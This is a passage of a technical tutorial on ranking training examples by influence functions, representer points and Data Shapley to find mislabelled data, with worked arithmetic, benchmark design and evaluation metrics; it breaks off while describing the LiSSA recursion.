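# Finding mislabelled training examples with influence functions, representer point selection and Data Shapley

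## Wrong labels in training data and three ways to score examples

Influence functions, representer point selection and Data Shapley each score the examples in a training set, the labelled data from which a machine-learning model learns. An example's score measures its effect on the trained model and can help find wrong labels. A wrong label often pulls the model away from what the rest of the data support, so a mislabelled example tends to get an unusual score. A person who checks the examples in order of score should therefore find the wrong labels early.

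Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed representer points. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced Data Shapley, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. All three papers present finding wrong labels as an application.

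### What a wrong label is and where it comes from

In a classification problem, every example has an input (such as a photograph, an email or a row of measurements) and a label that names its class. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, distinguish an example's true class from its observed label, which is the label recorded in the dataset. An example is mislabelled when the two differ, even if the input is correct. For instance, a legitimate email is mislabelled if a user accidentally marks it as spam.

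Some mislabelled examples are outliers, meaning they look unlike the rest of their class. But Frénay and Verleysen point out that where two classes overlap, a mislabelled example looks as ordinary as a correctly labelled one. A correctly labelled example can also be an outlier because it is rare. A score that measures how unusual an example is, or how much it harms the model, is therefore only indirect evidence about whether its label is wrong.

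The definition also assumes that a true label exists. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) allow that the true label for hate speech or sentiment may differ from one annotator to the next, in which case a disagreement need not be a mistake. Images can also have more than one correct label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, and found that a third of them show objects from more than one class. A single label for such an image can be correct but omit much of what the image shows.

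An annotator may mislabel an example because they lack information, such as a medical test result, or do not know enough to tell two classes apart. Other errors are clerical. Frénay and Verleysen cite estimates that encoding errors affect around 5% of real-world database entries when nobody takes specific measures against them. Chew and colleagues model an annotator's error as the sum of terms for the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. A second annotator will often catch a slip caused by fatigue but may give the same wrong answer on a hard item.

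Many of ImageNet's errors come from how its makers collected it. According to Volkov and colleagues, an image's label typically came from the search query that retrieved it, and crowd workers with minimal training checked it. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. Annotators determined which snake it was by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

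Language models now write many labels too, and they also make errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports F1 scores between 60.7 and 70.8 for three sets of machine-written labels for the names in OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text. F1 penalises both missed and spurious names, and perfect labels score 100. On another dataset, changing the prompt changed which kinds of error were most common. Wrong labels also occur in preference data, where each label records which of two chatbot answers is better. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 3.58% in HelpSteer, a dataset with human annotators.

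The measured rate of wrong labels depends on the dataset and on how thoroughly people check it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten well-known test sets, from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. Its estimate for ImageNet was 6%, while Volkov and colleagues estimated about 12% for the same images five years later. Part of the gap presumably comes from revised class definitions. Another part comes from the method, because Northcutt and his co-authors showed people only the 5,440 images that an algorithm had picked out and so could not count errors among the other 44,560.

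Besides lowering accuracy, wrong labels increase the number of training examples needed, lead to more complicated models and bias estimates of how frequent each class is (Frénay and Kabán, 2014, *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*). Biased frequency estimates are a serious problem when the class is a disease.

### Why people inspect in order of score

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, consider manual inspection the most reliable way to get labels right, but the work grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. A person who checks only a random fifth of the examples has less to read but will find only about a fifth of the wrong labels. Brunello and colleagues worked on FOLIO, a set of English sentences with translations into formal logic, where 42.5% of the translations in the validation split were wrong. Without guidance, they would have had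 to review more than 76% of the entries to make the set 90% correct. With a language model that flagged suspect entries and proposed corrections, they needed to review fewer than 20%.

In ranked inspection, one trains a model on the uncorrected data, computes a score for each training example and sorts the examples by score. The scoring method determines only this order. People then check the examples, starting with the most suspicious, and correct wrong labels until the budget runs out or errors become too rare to be worth the effort. Finally, one retrains the model on the corrected data.

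The human check is necessary because a suspicious score can have causes other than a wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition, the flagged items that turned out not to be errors were valid but hard samples. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Deleting all such images without checking them would therefore discard many correctly labelled ones, including some of the most informative.

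### The basic terms and a four-point example

A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The model in the four-point example has one parameter, θ, and predicts θx for the input x. The training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their recorded labels are −1, −1, +1 and −1. The true label of each point is the sign of its input, so the last label should be +1. It is a flipped label, meaning a wrong label planted on purpose.

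The loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded label; here it is half the squared difference, ½(θx − y)². Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small. Regularisation adds a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the model from following individual examples too closely. With a penalty of 1.25 θ², the training objective is

J(θ) = ¼ Σ ½(θxᵢ − yᵢ)² + 1.25 θ².

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it shows in which direction, and how steeply, a function rises. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient itself changes. With a single parameter both are ordinary numbers. The squares of the inputs sum to 10 and the products of input and label sum to 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2, which gives

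J′(θ) = ¼(10θ − 2) + 2.5θ = 5θ − 0.5.

The fitted model is θ = 0.1, where the gradient is zero. The Hessian is 5 everywhere, half from the data and half from the penalty. If the last point had the correct label, the products would sum to 6 and the fit would be θ = 0.3, so one flipped label reduces the slope by two thirds.

The training loss of an example is the model's error on it after training, measured here as half the squared difference between the prediction and the recorded label. At θ = 0.1 the model predicts −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. These predictions miss the labels by 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, so the losses are 0.32, 0.405, 0.405 and 0.72. The example with the flipped label has the highest loss, so a reviewer who starts with the highest loss finds it first.

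Training loss is the easiest score to compute, since it takes one pass over the data with a model that already exists, and any more elaborate method ought to outperform it. But it can fail when a large neural network memorises its training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that such networks can reach nearly zero training loss even when every label is random, and at that point correct and incorrect labels have similar losses.

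A more direct approach is to retrain the model without an example. The example's leave-one-out value is the performance of the model trained on all the data minus that of the model trained without the example. People usually measure performance on a validation set, labelled examples kept out of training. In the four-point example, the validation points are (−1, −1) and (1, +1). They repeat two of the training points to keep the arithmetic short, though one would avoid this in practice.

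Performance here is the negative of the average validation loss, so higher is better. Removing an example deletes its term from the sum in J(θ) but leaves the factor ¼ and the penalty unchanged. Without the flipped point, the condition for the minimum is 4θ − 1 = 0, so θ rises to 0.25. The validation loss falls from 0.405 to 0.281, so the point's leave-one-out value is −0.124. The other three points have positive values.

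| Input | Recorded label | True label | Training loss | θ after removal | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.095 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.405 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.405 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | −0.124 |

Even here, the leave-one-out value depends on the performance measure. If we take the sign of the prediction as the class and measure accuracy instead, the flipped point gets a value of zero, because the model classifies both validation points correctly with or without it.

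Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote of "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982. Training once on all n examples and then retraining without each one in turn takes n + 1 runs, which is five for the toy dataset and 50,001 for a collection of 50,000 images. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data also generally produce somewhat different models, and that variation can hide the effect of removing one example unless one repeats the runs many times.

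### What the three methods ask

Koh and Liang approximate the effect of leaving an example out by considering what would change if it had slightly less weight in training. For an infinitesimal change in weight, they compute the effect from the gradient and Hessian of the trained model, without retraining. Scaling this effect up to the example's full weight gives an estimate of what removing it would do. The method can estimate the effect on the parameters or on the loss at any chosen point. To look for wrong labels, Koh and Liang estimate each training example's effect on its own loss and inspect the examples with the largest effects first.

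Yeh and colleagues measure how much each training example contributes to the weights in a neural network's final layer. This layer typically multiplies its weights by features that the earlier layers have computed from the input. If training puts a squared penalty on those weights and runs until the gradient is zero, the weights exactly equal a sum with one term for each training example. The four-point model has only a final layer, and its θ of 0.1 is the sum of three positive terms and one negative term, which belongs to the flipped point. The method does not estimate the effect of removing an example, so Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count representer points among the estimates of leave-one-out influence.

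Ghorbani and Zou criticise the leave-one-out value for measuring an example's contribution only when all the other examples are present. Their Data Shapley value averages how much the example adds to performance when it joins subsets of the other examples, small ones as well as large. Each of the four points can join eight such subsets, including the empty one. The number doubles with every additional example, so for real datasets one has to sample. The value depends on the dataset, learning algorithm and performance measure, so the same patient's record may have a higher value for a logistic regression than for a neural network. To find wrong labels, Ghorbani and Zou inspect the examples in order, starting with the lowest value.

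The three methods also differ in what they need. Data Shapley needs performance scores, normally from a validation set with trusted labels. Koh and Liang's score for wrong labels and the representer weights need only the training data and the fitted model, so they can be used before anyone has verified any labels.

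## Building a test with known wrong labels

Measuring how well a ranking finds wrong labels requires knowing which labels are wrong. Ordinary datasets do not include that information, so researchers usually take labels they believe to be correct and change some on purpose. They hide the list of changed labels from the scoring method, then use it to count how many the ranking placed near the top.

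### The procedure

The starting labels can contain some errors, as long as there are far fewer of them than planted errors. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) plants errors in MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and similar datasets, assuming that the original errors are negligible by comparison. This is reasonable for MNIST but would not be for QuickDraw, which has a much higher error rate. The test counts original errors as correct labels, so it penalises a method that correctly ranks them near the top.

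The next step is to flip a known share of the labels, often 10% or 20%. *Integrated Influence* (2025), for instance, flips 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some studies flip more than half, which Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) call unrealistic in *AQuA*. A low share is closer to most real datasets but leaves fewer flips to count.

The next step is to train a model on the corrupted labels. The length of training matters because a network can memorise the flipped labels. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) chose when to stop by measuring accuracy on a validation set that also contained wrong labels, since real users rarely have a clean one. Their networks still memorised many flipped labels on three of seven tabular datasets.

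Once the method has scored each example, the sorting direction depends on what the score measures. Self-influence scores, which estimate an example's influence on its own loss, are sorted from high to low, while scores for how much an example helps on validation data, such as Data Shapley values, are sorted from low to high. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) tests influence scores of both kinds.

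The last step is to check each example, down to a chosen depth in the ranking, against the list of flipped labels. This assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Some studies also remove or correct the suspicious examples, retrain the model and measure its performance, which is a different test. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) found only a mild correlation between how well a method ranked wrong labels and how well the classifier performed after they deleted the most suspicious examples.

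### Which wrong label to plant

In uniform flipping, every example has the same probability η of receiving a wrong label, and each of the other K − 1 classes is equally likely. A picture of a cat is as likely to be labelled "truck" as "dog", each with probability η/(K − 1). George and colleagues instead give 30% of the examples a label drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. With two classes, about half of those draws return the true label, so only about 15% of the labels end up wrong.

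In class-dependent flipping, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. The simplest form is pair flipping, where all the flipped labels in a class change to the same other class. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) instead uses a confusion matrix T, which records how often a trained classifier mistakes class a for class b. A label then changes from a to b with probability

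p(a→b) = η · exp(T_ab) / Σ_{k≠a} exp(T_ak).

The distribution of flips depends heavily on whether T holds proportions or raw counts. If T holds proportions, a class that the classifier predicts for 10% of the examples in class a has a weight of e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, compared with 1 for a class it never predicts for them, so the flips are still close to uniform. If T holds raw counts, nearly all the flips may go to the class it most often confuses with a.

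Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a third design in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, which introduced TracIn, a score that sums products of gradients over checkpoints saved during training. They first trained a model on correct labels. Then, for 10% of the training data, they replaced the label with the wrong class that this model scored highest. The new label depends on the image, so one cat may be labelled a dog and another a frog.

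With only two classes, as in the four-point example, each point has only one possible wrong label, so the designs hardly differ. With more classes, uniform flips are usually the easiest to find. Most of them assign a class that looks nothing like the input, so the loss is high. They are also too scattered for the model to learn as a pattern. With ten classes and η = 20%, only about 2% of the cats carry any particular wrong label. Pair flipping gives the same wrong label to all of the mislabelled 20%, and the model partly learns it.

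Pickler and colleagues compared uniform and pair flips using a baseline that looks for wrong labels by their loss in the last round of training. They inspected as many examples as there were flips. At a noise rate of 20%, the baseline missed 9% of the uniform flips and 13% of the pair flips on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it missed 13% of the uniform flips and 49% of the pair flips.

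Flips to the highest-scoring wrong class should also be harder to find than uniformly random flips. A model trained on the corrupted data is likely to give the planted label a higher probability, so its loss and gradient on that example tend to be smaller. The planted label may even be correct if a photograph shows objects from two classes, as many ImageNet images do, because the highest-scoring "wrong" class may be the second object's class.

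### Counting what the ranking finds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have flipped labels and a reviewer has time to inspect 100. In random order, the reviewer finds about 10 flips, give or take 3. The recovery rate, or recall, is the share of all flips found after inspecting a given fraction of the data. If a scoring method places 80 flips among its first 100 examples, its recall is 80% after inspecting 10% of the data. Precision is the share of inspected examples that are flipped, which is also 80% here. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.8.

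All three numbers agree because the reviewer inspects exactly as many examples as there are flips. At other depths they differ, as this continuation of the example shows:

| Examples inspected | Flips found in random order | Flips found by the method | Precision | Recovery rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 100 | about 10 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
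| 200 | about 20 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The recovery curve plots the recovery rate against the share of the dataset inspected, from 0 to 100%. The area under it is 0.5 for a random order. A perfect ranking puts all the flipped labels first, so its curve reaches 100% recovery only when the share inspected equals the share flipped, η. The area is then 1 − η/2, or 0.95 when 10% of the labels are flipped.

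AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is easier to compare across noise rates. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) explains it as the probability that a mislabelled example gets a higher score than a correctly labelled one, when high scores are suspicious. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the noise rate. The two areas carry the same information:

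area under the recovery curve = η/2 + (1 − η) × AUROC.

Both areas cover the entire ranking, including the part that nobody will inspect, so AUROC can be high even when few flips appear near the top. For example, if a ranking places 90 correctly labelled examples first, then all 100 flips, then the other 810 correct examples, each flip outranks 810 of the 900 correct examples and the AUROC is 0.9. Yet a reviewer who inspects the first 100 examples finds only 10 flips, as many as expected from a random order. Average precision, the mean of the precision values at the positions where flips occur, is more sensitive to the top of the list and is only 0.33 here. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports it alongside AUROC.

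### What a fair comparison needs

In the table above, F1 peaks at 100 inspected examples, but only someone who knew the number of flips could choose that cut-off. A user who guessed a noise rate of 5% or 20% would get an F1 of 0.6 from the same ranking. Pickler and colleagues set the cut-off at the true noise rate for every method, which treats the methods alike but makes their absolute results look better than a user could expect. Reporting recovery rates after inspecting several fixed shares of the data avoids this problem.

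A method gains more if it also uses hidden information to compute its scores. Pickler and colleagues tested CTRL, which groups examples by how their losses change during training. They gave it the true noise rate, which a user would not have. In a further experiment, they also tuned its settings on 1% of the training examples, using knowledge of which of those labels were wrong. On a dataset with human errors, this reduced the share of wrong labels that CTRL missed from 45% to 26%. The same information reduced the share missed by last-round loss only from 34% to 33%.

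Every comparison should include training loss as a baseline, computed from the same model and evaluated after inspecting the same fraction of the training data. Without this baseline, a method may appear to do well only because the flipped labels were easy to find.

The test needs repeated runs with different random seeds because both the choice of flips and the training vary. If a method's true recovery rate is 80% and the flips behave independently, it will find between 76 and 84 of 100 flipped labels in only about three quarters of runs. *f-INE* (2025), which treats an influence score as a quantity that varies with training randomness, reports a lead over TracIn of 0.05% on MNIST. Such a small lead could easily disappear with other seeds. Results vary more on small datasets. In the study by Pickler and colleagues, the share of wrong labels missed by last-round loss had a spread of 0.07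 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.85 on a medical dataset with 1,700 training examples.

Testing at a single noise rate is not enough, because the ranking of the methods can change with the rate. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform flips, a version of CTRL missed 8.2% of the wrong labels and last-round loss missed 9.0%. At 50%, CTRL missed 11.9% and last-round loss missed 8.5%.

A study should also state whether it used a clean validation set, and for what. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* scores examples by their influence on clean validation data, whereas self-influence needs no such data, so comparing the two partly measures the value of the extra labels. Clean labels can also help through tuning. George and colleagues found that filtering usually improved the final classifier when they tuned on clean validation labels, but not when the validation labels contained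 errors.

### How real errors differ from planted ones

People are more likely to mislabel some examples than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that class-dependent flipping ignores this, because it gives every example in a class the same chance of being mislabelled. A blurred photo of a cat is then no more likely to be relabelled "dog" than a sharp one. The paper degrades the inputs in controlled ways to create label errors that depend on the example.

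Testing on real errors is harder because someone has to establish the true labels. Goswami and colleagues note that experts usually check only the examples a method has flagged, which measures the method's precision but not its recall. Measuring recall also requires trusted labels for the unflagged examples.

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, assembled image datasets with real label errors. In CIFAR-10N, three crowd workers relabelled each CIFAR-10 image. One version uses the majority label, and the other uses a wrong label if any worker gave one. Food-101N's labels came from the web, and people had verified 53,000 of them. Kuan and Mueller checked the labels of a set of handwritten Roman numerals themselves. For comparison, they added a version of CIFAR-10 with planted, class-dependent errors.

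Kuan and Mueller trained five kinds of image classifier and tested several scores for finding wrong labels. One score, self-confidence, is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Ranking by low self-confidence is the same as ranking by high cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, except that they always scored each example with a model that had not trained on it. The results below are for their most accurate classifier. The recovery rates are calculated from their published figures and assume a cut-off at the true noise rate.

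| Dataset | Source of wrong labels | Share wrong | AUROC | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planted | Class-dependent flips | 20% | 1.00 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | Crowd workers | 9% | 1.00 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10N, any error | Crowd workers | 40% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Food-101N | Web | 18% | 0.92 | 70% |
| Roman numerals | Various | 13% | 0.84 | 53% |

A strong classifier thus found almost all the human errors on CIFAR-10. The smaller network of Pickler and colleagues did much worse. Its last-round loss missed 34% of the majority-vote errors and 9% of the uniform flips, though the comparison is not exact because the noise rates were 9% and 20% respectively. Food-101N and the Roman numerals also contain images that belong to none of the available classes, an error that swapping labels cannot reproduce.

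Kuan and Mueller also tested entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty that ignores the recorded label. It had an AUROC of 0.76 on the majority-vote errors but 0.35 on the planted ones, which is worse than random. This is probably because crowd workers err on images that are hard for the model too, while the planting procedure also flips labels of clear images. A test with planted errors can therefore give the wrong impression of which score works.

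Evidence from text and tabular data supports the same conclusion. George and colleagues used 19 datasets to compare uniform flips with the errors of automatic labelling rules. These errors are most common where the rules conflict or fit the data badly. Filtering usually worked less well on them than on uniform flips, and success with uniform flips did not predict success with the rules' errors.

AQuA, the benchmark by Goswami and colleagues, covers more kinds of data but relies on planted errors to measure detection. It has 17 datasets of images, text, time series and tables, four types of label flip, and noise rates of 0%, 2%, 10% and 40%. It compares four detectors, none of which uses influence functions, representer values or Data Shapley to rank examples. SimiFeat, which checks each label against those of similar examples, did best overall. Uniform and pair flips were easier to detect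 than flips that depended on a classifier's confusions or on the individual example. Cleaning the data made no significant difference to most of the final classifiers.

AQuA's detection scores can be high even when a detector finds no wrong labels, because they average the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for correct labels, weighted by how common each kind of label is. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.85 at a noise rate of 10%, and 0.76 on average over the rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. AUM is a detector that compares the model's score for the recorded class with its highest score for any other class. Its average for uniform flips was between 0.73 and 0.76 on every dataset reported, so it may have flagged almost nothing.

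## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing one example

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example by extrapolating from the effect of a slight change in its weight. Each of the n examples has weight 1/n in the average loss, and removing one reduces its weight to zero.

### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z with parameters θ, and let J(θ) be the training objective, which is the average loss plus any penalty. Koh and Liang add a small amount ε to the weight of z, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The parameters θ(ε) minimise this sum, and θ̂ = θ(0) is the original fit.

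The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian H of the objective times dθ/dε. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ̂), because the rest of its derivative has a factor of ε. This leaves H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The minus sign means that extra weight on an example moves the parameters in a direction that reduces its loss. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They can move far in directions where the objective is nearly flat, because this adds little to the total loss on the other examples, but they hardly move in directions where it curves steeply.

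Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated change in the parameters is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). In the four-point example, the flipped point has gradient (0.2 + 1) × 2 = 2.4. With H = 5 and n = 4, removing it should raise θ by 2.4/20 = 0.12, from 0.1 to 0.22, while retraining without it gives 0.25.

The chain rule turns the effect on the parameters into an effect on the loss at any other point z′:

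influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a positive value means more weight on z would increase the loss at z′, so z is harmful there. Some papers instead report the effect of removing the example, which reverses the sign, so sorting by these scores requires knowing which convention was used.

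### Where the assumptions enter

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. If training stops early, the remaining gradient adds a term to the Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. Koh and Liang show that this term is approximately the same for every example, so the ranking may still be useful if the parameters are close to a minimum.

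The objective must also have second derivatives. The hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, is zero for examples well on the right side of the decision boundary and has a kink where its derivative jumps. Koh and Liang found that influence functions considerably overestimated the effect of removing training examples from a support vector machine. When they replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.95.

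Strict convexity means that the objective curves upwards in every direction, so it has only one minimum. Koh and Liang also assume that the Hessian is positive definite, with positive curvature in all directions, so that its inverse exists. Logistic regression with a squared penalty meets both conditions. Neural networks usually do not. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the networks' loss surfaces are often flat or curved downwards in some directions and that training rarely runs to convergence.

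Finally, the formula treats removal as a small change. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the example's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for an example responds to that example's own label. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) compares the influence estimate with a Newton step that leaves the example out of the Hessian. In linear and logistic regression, the Newton estimate is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. The flipped point has h = 2²/(4 × 5) = 0.2, so its Newton estimate is 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. This gives exactly the retrained θ of 0.25 because the objective is quadratic.

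At low leverage the correction is negligible. At h = 0.9 in linear regression, the influence function captures only about 2% of the true change in the example's own loss. In ordinary least squares the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so large errors are most likely when a large model is fitted to a small dataset. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) likewise reports that influence functions become less accurate once the two numbers are comparable. It credits the statistician Pregibon with noticing in 1981 how accurate the Newton step is for logistic regression.

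### What damping changes

When the Hessian H is not positive definite, the usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where λ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of H are the loss's curvatures along perpendicular directions. Damping adds λ to each eigenvalue, so a large enough λ makes them all positive. Strengthening a squared penalty on the parameters changes the Hessian in the same way.

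Damping also changes the scores, because the formula divides the gradient's component along a direction with curvature μ by μ + λ instead of μ. With λ = 0.1, a component along a direction with curvature 10 counts almost as much as before, while one along a direction with curvature 0.01 counts one eleventh as much. As λ grows, differences in curvature matter less, and the score comes to depend on the gradients alone.

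Koh and Liang tested damping on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 iterations, the network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite. With a damping term of λ = 0.01, they predicted how removing each of the 100 most influential images would change the loss. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after 30,000 further training steps without the image.

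A common alternative is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. But Klochkov and Liu (2024) explain in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* that the score then approximates a different kind of retraining, in which the model must stay close to its present parameters and predictions while the weight of one example changes. The score may still rank wrong labels well, but one can no longer check it against ordinary leave-one-out values.

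### Two scores for finding wrong labels

Self-influence applies the formula with z′ = z. The result is never positive when the Hessian is positive definite, since more weight on an example reduces its own loss. People therefore usually drop the minus sign:

self-influence of z = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This value divided by n estimates how much the example's loss would rise if the model were trained without that example. A high value means the model fits the example largely because it was trained on that example, which is typical of mislabelled examples.

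Influence on validation loss replaces L(z′, θ̂) with the average loss over a validation set. More positive values mean greater estimated harm to predictions on other data, so a reviewer starts with the most positive. In the four-point example, the gradient of the validation loss is −0.9, so each training point's score is 0.9/5 = 0.18 times its gradient.

| Input | Recorded label | Gradient | Self-influence | Influence on validation loss | Estimated leave-one-out value | Actual leave-one-out value |
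|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1.6 | 0.512 | −0.288 | 0.072 | 0.095 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.162 | −0.162 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.9 | 0.162 | −0.162 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.4 | 1.152 | 0.432 | −0.108 | −0.124 |

Both scores rank the flipped point first, but they rank the point at −2 differently. That point has the second-highest self-influence because it lies far from zero and strongly affects the slope. But its label is correct and it moves the slope in the right direction, so it has the most helpful influence on the validation loss. Self-influence cannot distinguish a rare, correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one when the model depends equally on both.

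Influence on validation loss can make that distinction, but only if the validation set has trustworthy labels and covers the relevant kinds of input. A mislabelled example may score close to zero if no validation example resembles it.

### How self-influence differs from training loss

For logistic regression with labels −1 and +1, let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label y. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)yx, where x is the input. Putting this into the formula gives

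self-influence = (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x.

Any penalty enters through H. The leverage term xᵀH⁻¹x does not contain the example's own label, and it is large for unusual inputs, such as an email full of words that few other emails contain. Dorseuil and colleagues give the same factorisation in a slightly different form, where their leverage h equals p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x/n.

The training loss, −log p, and (1 − p)² both fall as p rises, so if every example had the same leverage term, ranking by loss and ranking by self-influence would give the same order. Suppose instead that email A has p = 0.1 and a leverage term of 1, while email B has p = 0.4 and a leverage term of 4. A has the higher loss (2.30 against 0.92), but B has the higher self-influence (0.36 × 4 = 1.44 against 0.81).

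The rankings by loss and by self-influence can differ most among the examples that the model fits worst, which a reviewer sees first. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9, but (1 − p)² rises only from 0.81 to just under 1. The self-influence ranking of badly fitted examples therefore depends mainly on leverage.

This can help find wrong labels, because a high-leverage example pulls the model towards its own label, so its training loss understates its conflict with the rest of the data. In linear regression, an example's error when the model is trained with it is 1 − h times its error when the model is trained without it, where h is its leverage. For the flipped point, the error is 1.2 when the model is trained with it and 1.5 when it is not. A score that increases with leverage compensates for the smaller training error, but it also ranks unusual examples with correct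 labels higher.

Dorseuil and colleagues instead used the score to find the training examples whose presence in the data an attacker could most easily detect. They computed it for the last layer of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The 5% of examples with the highest scores included 62% of the most exposed 1%, compared with 54% for the top 5% ranked by training loss. High self-influence thus indicates that a model's behaviour depends on having seen the example, which can also happen when the label is correct.

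### Computing the scores without forming the Hessian

The number of entries in a model's Hessian is the square of its number of parameters. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for the ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, which a computer can still store and invert. A network with 11 million parameters would have a Hessian with 121 trillion entries.

The formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector, which one can compute from products of the Hessian itself with vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. One can approximate it by computing the gradient slightly ahead of and slightly behind the current parameters and dividing the difference by the distance between the two points. In the four-point example, the gradient rises from −0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ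 = 0.2, which gives 1/0.2 = 5. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product and takes about as much computation per example as a gradient.

Conjugate gradients uses these products to solve Hu = v, which gives u = H⁻¹v. It does this by minimising ½uᵀHu − vᵀu, whose gradient, Hu − v, is zero at the solution. At each step it chooses a search direction that does not undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it finishes after at most p steps, and a good approximation usually takes far fewer. Each step needs a Hessian-vector product over the whole training set, which is slow for large datasets.

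For these, Koh and Liang used a stochastic recursion known as LiSSA. Without the random sampling, it starts from u₀ = v and repeats

uⱼ = v + (I − H)uⱼ₋₁.

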